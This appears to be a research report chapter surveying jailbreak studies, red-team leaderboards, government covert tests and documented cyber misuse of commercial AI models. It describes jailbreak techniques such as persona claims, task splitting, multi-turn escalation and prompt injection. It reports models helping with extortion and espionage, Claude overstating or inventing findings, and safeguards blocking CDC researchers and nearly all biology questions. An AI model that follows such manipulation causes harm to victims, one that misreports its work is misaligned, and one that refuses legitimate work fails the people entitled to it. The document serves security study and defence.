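Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, found far lower success rates for 448 jailbreak prompts. They tested them with 161 harmful requests on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, and had people label the answers. The average success rate was between 20% and 29%, depending on the type of prompt, even though they counted anything short of a refusal as a success. Only four prompts worked more than half the time across all the requests and models and also drew reasonably informative answers.

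The prompts' popularity doesn't seem to explain the gap between the two studies. When Shen and colleagues tested 129 prompts from their smaller clusters on GPT-3.5, the average success rate was 64.4%, almost as high as for the widely shared prompts. The choice of questions probably matters more, since the models would have answered many of Shen and colleagues' questions without a jailbreak prompt.

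OpenAI's updates eventually stopped most of the prompts from working. The average success rate of the widely shared prompts was 68.5% on the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 67.1% on the June version, but only 10.3% on the November version. The November version still answered 41.6% of the plain questions, so adding a jailbreak now made an answer less likely. It also refused simple arithmetic when the question came with one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added a safeguard that detected the jailbreaks. But rewording the prompts restored part of their effect, and three little-known ones still worked more than 80% of the time.

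People can keep copying a prompt after it stops working, so the number of copies is poor evidence of how many people got harmful help.

### The largest collection

JailbreakDB, the newest large collection, contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Hong, Wu and colleagues released it in 2025 and have since revised it. Their survey describing it is also called *SoK*, but it is not the one that reported the Security Cube tests.

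The size of the combined dataset is a poor measure of how much jailbreaking people do, because four datasets that researchers built for their own work supply about 81% of the prompts. The collections by Shen and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues together supply about 0.4%. Some entries are not jailbreaks in the sense used here, such as the 515 from AdvBench, which are plain harmful requests.

JailbreakDB can still help a developer train or test a filter, as long as the developer doesn't assume that prompts common in the dataset are also common in actual attacks. Hong and colleagues advise anyone testing a defence to sample as evenly as possible across the sources and report a separate result for each. Otherwise, a filter could score well just by recognising the style of one or two research projects.

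### Who can write a working jailbreak

Yu and colleagues also studied how people write jailbreaks. They recruited 92 people through social media and word of mouth, and asked each to get GPT-3.5 to produce a believable fake news story. Half rated themselves as novices at jailbreaking and half as more expert. In each group, 23 of the 46 people could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts. Nobody saw an example of a jailbreak beforehand. Participants could try as often as they liked, starting a new conversation each time. Annotators scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed story.

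The experts tended to score higher, and some novices got only refusals. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the story, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. These plain requests all failed, as did the small changes that 21 novices tried next, such as telling the model to override its restrictions.

Other novices did better by inventing a well-meaning purpose for the request. Everyone who claimed to be protecting somebody got at least one detailed answer. Most of the experts imitated jailbreaks they already knew. The prompts from novices were more varied, possibly because novices had fewer examples in mind.

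Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to people's best scores ($p=0.12$), though a study of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. Full automation had a clearer effect. Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite 766 of the participants' failed prompts, for up to 100 rounds each, and 729 eventually worked.

The study is good evidence that people with little experience could jailbreak GPT-3.5 for this task, but much weaker evidence about newer systems or more dangerous requests. GPT-3.5 was a far easier target than Anthropic's 2025 classifier prototype, and a novice can judge a fake news story more easily than instructions for a weapon. Participants rated their own skill, and few gave themselves 8 or above out of 10, so the study provides little evidence about what the most skilled people can do.

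### Why people do it

Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) in December 2022 and January 2023, just as ChatGPT was becoming popular. They began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each to suggest others. The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

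Most of the people who wrote these prompts did so in their own time, mainly because they enjoyed it. They were curious about what a model would do, treated jailbreaking as a game, or used the model's strange answers to make art. Apart from the professionals, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt.

Other motives were more practical. Some participants tested models for a company or did research on them, and others hoped to be hired to do so. Many mentioned the attention a good post could attract, and one had reached about 100,000 people with a single tweet.

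Many participants in the study by Inie and colleagues were worried about harm, and for some this came close to protest, though the study does not list protest as a motive. One wanted people to see that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control. Another wanted to warn developers that some applications were unsafe to build until prompt injection was solved.

Inie and colleagues call this activity "red teaming", although most of the participants did not work for the developer whose model they attacked. They also describe it as non-malicious, but acknowledge that people would be unlikely to confess a crime to an interviewer. Their method favoured people who shared their work openly, so the interviews are evidence about the hobby but not about criminal use. Companies benefited from the hobby, because even professional red teams drew on Twitter posts when they assembled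 their tools.

### What the sellers were selling

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied people who offered language models for crime. Of the 212 "malicious LLM applications" they examined, only 14 were commercial services, which they found by searching 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums. The other 198 were chatbots that members of the public had set up on two ordinary hosting platforms. The researchers included a chatbot if it could produce usable-looking malicious code, a readable phishing email (a message meant to trick someone into giving up passwords or money) or a scam web page.

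Nearly all the public chatbots consisted of a jailbreak prompt placed in front of an existing model, such as GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude or an open-weight model.

Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 commercial services, some free and some by paying. In the six cases they could settle directly, the seller had not built a model. Three of these services were jailbreak prompts packaged as a product, one resold access to GPT-3.5, and two resold access to older OpenAI models that Lin and colleagues class as uncensored. The models behind the other three services were harder to identify, but one seller's files led to a version of the open-weight model Llama 2 that someone had altered to answer freely.

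Lin and colleagues paid for three criminal chatbot services and never received access, and forum users reported similar scams. One of the three sellers had received about $28,000 in cryptocurrency in less than two months. These payments are good evidence of demand for criminal chatbots, but they don't show that the buyers received one.

The services also depended on companies that could cut them off. By March 2024, five of the nine had stopped working, three because OpenAI had retired the models they used and two because their websites had shut down. A larger share of the public chatbots survived, with 150 of the 198 still available several months after Lin and colleagues reported them to the platforms.

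On one of the platforms, these chatbots averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for a sample of popular ordinary ones. Some of that use may have been criminal, and some may have been people asking for a joke or testing whether the jailbreak worked. The platform's counts do not distinguish between them.

### How the market changed

By 2025, people who wanted an unrestricted model had less reason to pay for one. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study led by the same researcher, identified 11,598 open-weight models without proper safeguards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The team inferred this from records of how each model was made and what data was used, then checked a random sample of 84, all of which lacked safeguards. On underground forums, experienced users were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for the paid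 services.

The 11,598 models are not all criminal tools, since they include ordinary base models, which have had no refusal training. One of these has the highest download count in the study, more than 19 million. Lin and colleagues also found 52 web applications running on models without safeguards. Some offered malicious code or help with hacking, and others erotic role-play or unrestricted chat.

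In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas examined how members of cybercrime forums talk about AI. They searched a large archive of posts for AI-related words, found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Until late 2024, sellers advertised new jailbroken or retrained models on most of the major forums. Many members asked for free access, but very few discussed whether the products were useful.

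Forum members who adopted AI mostly chose mainstream products. Those who could already program used them to write and check code, while beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from AI. AI made the most difference to schemes that were already heavily automated, such as manipulating search results and running fake social media accounts. Hughes and colleagues conclude that people have overstated the role of jailbroken models in teaching people to hack, partly because newcomers join these forums for the company as well as the knowledge. They also see encouraging signs that safeguards are limiting harm.

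Their conclusions apply to the everyday cybercrime underground, since they did not set out to study governments or serious organised crime. Their main sample ends six months before the release of Claude Fable 5, and models have become much better at hacking since then. A further sample, which runs to July 2026, shows a rapid rise in the number of threads mentioning Claude early that year. Those counts measure interest in the model, including from people who used it legally or whose requests it refused.

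## Audits and red-team tests of systems in public use

Outside testers have reached apparently contradictory conclusions about commercial AI systems. By the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had jailbroken every system it had tested. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models and, for two of the models, found no attack that worked reliably. These tests, and several others from 2026, differed in what the testers attacked, how hard they tried and what they counted as success.

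### From 10 minutes to seven hours

AISI looks for universal jailbreaks that could take a user through a harmful process requiring many answers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's red team, measured a system's resistance by how long the team needed to break it. One model took about 10 minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

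Davies calls this a rough measure. The team already knew the public attack it used to break the first model, so the 10 minutes included very little searching. The seven hours are also how long experts took, and a novice might never have found the same jailbreak. The team had two years of practice and had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find and fix attacks.

Davies attributes the improvement to companies' spending on safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The evidence comes from a competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a security company, in which people attacked many models. Davies compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2=0.097$).

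Models have meanwhile become more capable, and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken. A company that waits for more capable models to resist attacks on their own may therefore release a model that is more useful to an attacker and nearly as easy to jailbreak.

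AISI also found that safeguards varied widely within and between models. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. A company can therefore report strong results in biological weapons tests while people post other harmful answers from the same model on social media within hours of its release. Among the latest models from different companies, the time needed ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

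### The price of a universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to models from four companies. The FAR.AI team collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and built a toolkit that combines them automatically. The toolkit generated 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations.

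The researchers tested the attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Because running every attack on every request would have cost too much, they tried an attack on all 72 requests in a field only if it had succeeded on at least half of eight requests and then on at least half of another 24. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72.

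| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expertise made a large difference against the two models that were jailbroken. About 6% of the random attacks were universal against Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert mostly found more ways to exploit the same weaknesses, since the fields that were easiest to break at random were also the easiest for the expert. A developer could use a low-effort random search to find where a model needs more protection.

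Newer versions were not always safer. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other fields, the expert found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

Three automated scores determined whether an answer counted as a successful attack. Staff labelled 600 answers to check the scoring and found that it had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. Staff found no successful attacks among 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, so the check could not measure how often the scoring misses successes on those models.

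### How FAR.AI estimated the cost

Each average in the table is FAR.AI's spending on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The 63 for Grok, at $58 each, cost about $3,700 in total. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch announcement, uses these averages when it describes Grok and Gemini as having broken "for under $300".

An average counts near-copies of the same idea as separate discoveries, and an attacker may need only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also modelled a single attacker who tries attacks in random order and stops at the first reliable one. The attacker tests each attack on eight requests and drops it unless at least half succeed. The survivors face a total of 103 requests, enough to be fairly confident that an attack meets the 75% standard. The expected cost is

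$$\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{N}{W}\times r$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt, $\bar s$ is the share of attacks that pass the first check, $N$ is the number of attacks in the pool, and $W$ is the number expected to pass both checks. The factor $r$ is 1 if the successful attacks are all distinct and higher if many are near-copies.

Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents, one attack in 10 passes the first check, and one in 20 passes both checks. Testing an attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the attacker tests about 20 attacks to find one that passes both, which takes 350 attempts and costs $35. Without the first check, the same search would take 2,060 attempts and cost $206.

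By this method, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, depending on the field. Neither model had a universal jailbreak in biology. The launch announcement therefore wrongly suggests that $58 bought an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain". The "under $300" figure for Gemini depends on using the average.

For a model where they found no universal jailbreak, the researchers calculated a lower bound on the cost of finding one. If a random attack works with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ attacks all fail is $(1-p)^N$, which drops below 5% once $p$ is greater than about $3/N$. They therefore set $W$ to 3 in the formula and concluded, with 95% confidence, that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

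The bound is the same for Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the biology results for Grok and Gemini. It reflects the size of FAR.AI's search and cannot be used to rank the models that resisted the attacks.

The dollar figures are a useful but imperfect measure of security. If a company doubled the price of its API, its model would cost twice as much to break, even if its safeguards had not improved. The estimates also leave out the cost of building the toolkit, the attacker's time and the risk that the developer will close the attacker's account. Timm and colleagues treat the figures as a comparison of difficulty, not as the price an attacker without their tools would pay.

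Other choices made the test easier on the models. It left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. These can work well against the best-defended systems but cost more to run. Davies and others published one such attack in 2026. The researchers did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the successes may have been useless to an attacker.

The test used only harmful requests, so a model could do well by refusing too much. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, when its safeguards still blocked almost all questions about biology. Anthropic relaxed them in August. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that addresses excessive refusals by testing both whether refusals withstand common attacks and whether models still answer harmless requests.

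### Newer models and other rankings

Newer models have replaced most of those that FAR.AI tested in July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has reports on 78 models. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse cover 54 models and measure the chance that a jailbreak will succeed on the first try. For chemical weapons, the rate was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both tested in November 2026. Neon's rate for biological weapons was 6.2%.

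For chemical weapons, an attacker would have about an even chance of at least one success after 12 tries on Neon or 50 on Astra, if tries were independent. Gray Swan counted a single break as a success, whereas FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal only if one attack worked on at least 54 of 72 requests. A model with no universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's standard could therefore still have a success rate above zero in Gray Swan's test.

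*CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security vendor F5 Labs, ranks Grok 4.7 High third, behind two Claude models. Grok's developer may have improved its safeguards since version 4.5, or F5's attacks may have been easier to resist. Telling which would require running the same test on both versions.

### Covert tests for the US Congress

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested finished products without telling the companies. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms as of April 2026. Meyer's *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (2026) reports that the investigators posed as ordinary users.

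GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of two scenarios, an attack meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform produced a plan in under 12 hours. Each platform at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators then got past these safeguards with common techniques. They checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that the information was feasible.

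According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), all four companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) replied to GAO in writing that they continually test their systems and use several layers of security. They added that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, still considered the technology potentially dangerous "in its current state".

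Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, plans hearings in January 2027, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

GAO's test is good evidence of what a persistent user could get from these products in spring 2026, because the investigators faced the safeguards the companies applied to ordinary accounts. Those safeguards did react, but detecting a harmful conversation is evidently not enough to stop a user who can continue with a different prompt or another account.

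The test is weaker evidence about how often such an attempt would work. GAO tried each platform only once, and a method that worked half the time would succeed on all four platforms one time in 16. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because GAO did not disclose which platform produced which plan and used a different scenario for two of the platforms.

The method GAO describes also doesn't measure uplift. It has no comparison group of people planning the same attacks with a search engine, so it can't show how much time or skill the chatbots saved. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

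### Biological questions over several turns

Cisco, a networking and security company, tested whether a conversation could gradually lead a chatbot past its restrictions on biological weapons. The researchers got restricted information from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. The article also reports that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Safeguards can apparently let through a carefully managed conversation and still block people responding to an outbreak.

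The 88% success rate in the article's headline may not describe this test. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, which compares 15 models, reports success rates between 7.89% and 88.30% for attacks over several turns. If the headline's figure comes from that comparison, it is the success rate against the most vulnerable of the 15 models and does not measure how often ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave out information about biological weapons.

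The comparison is more useful for showing how much the result depends on the length of the attack. With a single prompt, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% on GPT-5.4, which makes the two models look almost equally safe. Over several turns, the rates rose to 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% for GPT-5.4. For eight of the 15 models, the single-prompt and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points. Three Amazon models, however, resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts.

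A setting can affect the success of attacks as much as the choice of model. When Cisco turned on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell by 44.83 percentage points. People using an application built on that model might not know which mode its developer chose. Audits therefore need to report the settings along with the model's name.

### Violent and sexualised images

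Image generators have safeguards and can be jailbroken too. A developer can check the written request, the finished image or both. A filter that checks only the request may miss a harmful image, because an innocent-sounding request can produce one.

In June 2026 the British AI security company Mindgard reported that ordinary users could get ChatGPT to make violent and sexualised images. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026), citing the BBC, describes pictures of sexual violence and gruesome crime scenes. Mindgard's researchers got them by making small, harmless-looking changes to prompts people had been using for humorous pictures. They warned that the same weakness could let users make sexual images of real people without their consent.

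OpenAI replied that it had investigated and had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". The statement includes no before-and-after test, so it is unclear whether the fix stopped the whole group of prompts or only the wording Mindgard reported. OpenAI's updates in 2023 blocked most of the jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, but rewording them restored part of their effect, which is a reason for caution about this fix.

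Tests of image jailbreaks also need a different standard of success. False instructions for making a weapon may be useless, but an image can do harm without being accurate. A fake sexual picture can hurt the person it depicts as soon as someone shares it. One such picture may be enough to cause harm, so a test that looks only for universal jailbreaks would miss much of the danger.

### Bug bounties and private reports

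A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find a flaw and report it privately. The developer decides who may take part, which systems they may attack and what counts as a success. After confirming a report, the developer pays the finder and tries to fix the flaw.

Bounties bring in people with different skills, and the developer pays only for results. But bounty hunters look for what the rules reward. If the reward is for a universal jailbreak in biology, they have little reason to look for narrow jailbreaks or ways to generate violent images.

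An unclaimed bounty is also some evidence about how much work a jailbreak takes. If many skilled people believed they could win a large reward with a few days' work, somebody would probably have tried. But the evidence is weak when few people know about the offer or meet the entry conditions. A criminal with a working jailbreak might also earn more by using it than by reporting it.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. It calls for AI companies to adopt a disclosure system like the one cybersecurity has used for decades. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which gave the companies an unredacted copy of its leaderboard report before publication. Governments, safety institutes and established security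 researchers can request that copy, while the public version omits details that could help an attacker.

### What a failed search proves

A successful jailbreak shows that a particular version of a system is not secure against that kind of attack. An unsuccessful search proves much less, because another attacker may try longer or have a better idea. AISI's team took just over seven hours to jailbreak one model, and would have reported no jailbreak if it had stopped after six.

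FAR.AI's results show that many universal jailbreaks could exist even when a search finds none. After 1,000 random attacks with no universal jailbreak in a field, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks drawn the same way would be universal. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so a rate of 0.3% would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Even if none of these combinations worked, an attack from outside the collection might work.

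The 500 expert-chosen attacks strengthen the result because they did much better than random ones on Grok and Gemini. But the expert did not tailor them to any particular model. A determined attacker would study Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and adjust after each failure.

Outside testers may also have too little time for that kind of search. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some now get days to study a model before its release, down from weeks. A developer who cites an outside test as evidence of safety should therefore state how long it lasted, what access the testers had and whether they could revise their attacks.

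### Why all four broke in one test and two held in another

In GAO's tests, Claude and ChatGPT both produced attack plans. A few months later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The results differ partly because the products had changed. GAO tested in spring 2026, before Anthropic released Fable 5, and did not publish details of the models it used.

The tests also differed in method and in what counted as success. GAO's investigators could spend hours changing their approach, and they needed only one feasible plan from each platform. FAR.AI's attacks used fixed text and had to work on at least three-quarters of the requests in a field. A model could therefore resist every attack of that kind and still give a patient person enough information for one plan.

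Results also depend on which harm is tested. AISI needed about 30 times as long to break one model's safeguards on biology as to break its safeguards on other subjects. In FAR.AI's test, even the models whose safeguards failed on other subjects did not fail on biology. Testers who concentrate on biological weapons will usually face a company's strongest safeguards.

These differences make it hard to tell how much safeguards improved during 2026. AISI's times and the contrast between the models in FAR.AI's test are good evidence that investment can make a closed model much harder to break, at least in the fields a company chooses to protect. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Gleave had until recently been pessimistic about building effective defences against people trying to cause the greatest possible harm. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025)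 concluded that no current system was immune to misuse, and none of the 2026 tests shows otherwise.

An attacker can also choose among models. *Security Stress Test* (2026), an earlier FAR.AI study, found that low-skill attacks on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every field tested, including chemical and biological weapons. A jailbreak published for the previous DeepSeek model still worked without changes. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken copy of V4-Pro to write harmful requests for their own test, because they needed a model that would not refuse.

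Strong safeguards on Claude or ChatGPT protect the public most when the attacker needs an ability that weaker models lack. If DeepSeek can already give the same help, an attacker whom Claude refuses can switch to it.

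## Reported misuse in cyberattacks

Attackers can use a model by jailbreaking it, using stolen access, running an open-weight model, or making only requests that look legitimate. AI companies and government agencies have described all four methods since late 2024, and some attackers combined them. Most of the detailed cases come from Anthropic, which can read what people asked Claude to do but sees little of what they did elsewhere.

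### Stolen access to Microsoft's image service

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network collected customers' login details from public sources, used them to log in to accounts with AI services, changed what the services would do and resold the access. Buyers made nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

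A stolen customer key normally leaves the developer's safeguards in place, so the network also needed a way around them. Law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, notes that the lawsuit alleges both stolen API keys and "technical circumvention measures". The sellers also gave buyers detailed instructions for making the forbidden images. Microsoft kept the prompts out of its court filings, so outsiders can't tell how much of this was jailbreaking and how much was tampering with the software around the model.

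A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on, and some members began blaming one another. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people for criminal prosecution.

### Extortion of at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

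Claude helped break into networks and made some of the decisions about how to do it and which data to take. It analysed the victims' stolen financial records to work out how much to demand, then wrote the ransom notes.

In standing instructions to Claude, the criminal falsely claimed to be an authorised security tester. A model can't check such a claim, so the lie may explain why Claude helped with the break-ins. But it can't fully explain why Claude helped with the extortion, because an authorised tester has no reason to write ransom notes. Anthropic does not report whether Claude would have refused without the lie.

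Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity and shared technical details with partners. It does not say whether any victim paid.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, though it called the sponsorship "suspected" in a later report. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

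People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. Claude did most of the work in between, including searching the stolen data for useful intelligence. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests but did not define a unit of work, so the percentage is only a rough guide to how much labour the operators saved.

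Claude's training should have made it refuse, and Anthropic considers role-play the key to how the operators got past it. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was helping with defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate and gave them to separate instances of Claude, so an instance given only one task had little evidence that the story was false.

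The operation's sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities.

The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting login details that did not work. These errors could be a jailbreak tax, or Claude might have made the same mistakes for a real security tester.

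### Cases from Google

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes similar behaviour by hackers linked to China and North Korea, who wanted help from Gemini models in finding software flaws. One group told Gemini a false story about being security experts, a tactic Google calls "persona-driven jailbreaking". Another sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check ways of exploiting them.

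Google has also described an unusually clear example of a false story changing a model's answer. A user asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system they had already compromised, and Gemini declined. The user then claimed to be in a hacking competition, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. Repeating the request without the story might also have worked, because models' answers are partly random, but the user evidently found the story useful and kept using it for several weeks.

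The most serious case in Google's May report may not have involved a jailbreak. Criminals were planning to attack many organisations through a software flaw that its developers did not know about. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, because the attack code had features typical of AI writing, including an invented severity score. It doesn't believe the model was Gemini. Google told the software's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

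The evidence in that case was the code, with no record of the conversation that produced it. The criminals might have deceived a commercial model, used an open-weight one, or asked a model to review the software without mentioning an attack.

Google's later reports describe more automation. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, covers a September report on criminals and state-backed hackers using AI to expand their operations. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) was describing a shift to autonomous attacks.

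### Anthropic's 2026 cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The most extensive was a spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

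The spies used AI at every stage, from drawing up lists of targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. If a security product detected their malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the software development kit for a drone's vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

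Anthropic does not describe a jailbreak in this operation. The spies may not have needed one for most tasks, or Anthropic may have left it out of its account to avoid helping other attackers.

The same report describes several criminal groups that Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records. One suspected affiliate broke into a software company, extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and then collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate clients in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

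These operators often gave Claude a general goal and left it to work out the rest, sometimes without understanding the victim's systems themselves. This is good evidence that Claude made them more capable, although Anthropic has no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with the authorities and victims.

The affiliates also stole AI keys from the organisations they attacked. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, which gave them free computing and made the key's owner look responsible. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacker targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets, and broke into at least 14.

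In another case, a group of Chinese speakers, at least two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. In one month, one of their automated searches found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment.

A Russian-speaking criminal used prompt injection to steal AI keys from an AI company's automated testing system, by planting instructions in material that the system processed. The criminal then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but never got access to one.

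Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. This is weak evidence that the safeguards worked, because Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the period ended and was suspended for part of that time. Attackers may also have preferred cheaper models or escaped detection.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Individual cases can't show how attackers usually use AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It summarises each account's activity and matches it to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

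The most common uses came before a break-in. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised computer to others in the same network. This figure may be low partly because the bans stopped some people before they got that far.

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile ($T$), the model's contribution to the harm ($M$) and the actual or potential impact ($I$). A traditional risk formula multiplies its factors, so that one zero makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues chose to add theirs:

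$$R=T+M+I$$

Someone who writes working malware but never uses it can therefore have a high score. Guru and colleagues wanted to catch such people early, so the score measures how worrying an account is and cannot be used to count successful attacks.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI is helping people carry out more dangerous operations, though they say better detection may have contributed to the rise.

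The share of dangerous accounts can rise even if their number does not. Suppose the first half of the year had 34 accounts with at least a medium score and 66 with a low one. If the second half had the same 34 but only 27 low-scoring accounts, the share with at least a medium score would rise from 34% to 56%.

The change in what people asked for is better evidence of a real shift. Requests related to looking up user accounts inside a victim's network became 8.9% more common, while those for developing attack tools fell by 12%. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves, so people seem to have been asking for different kinds of help but not a wider range.

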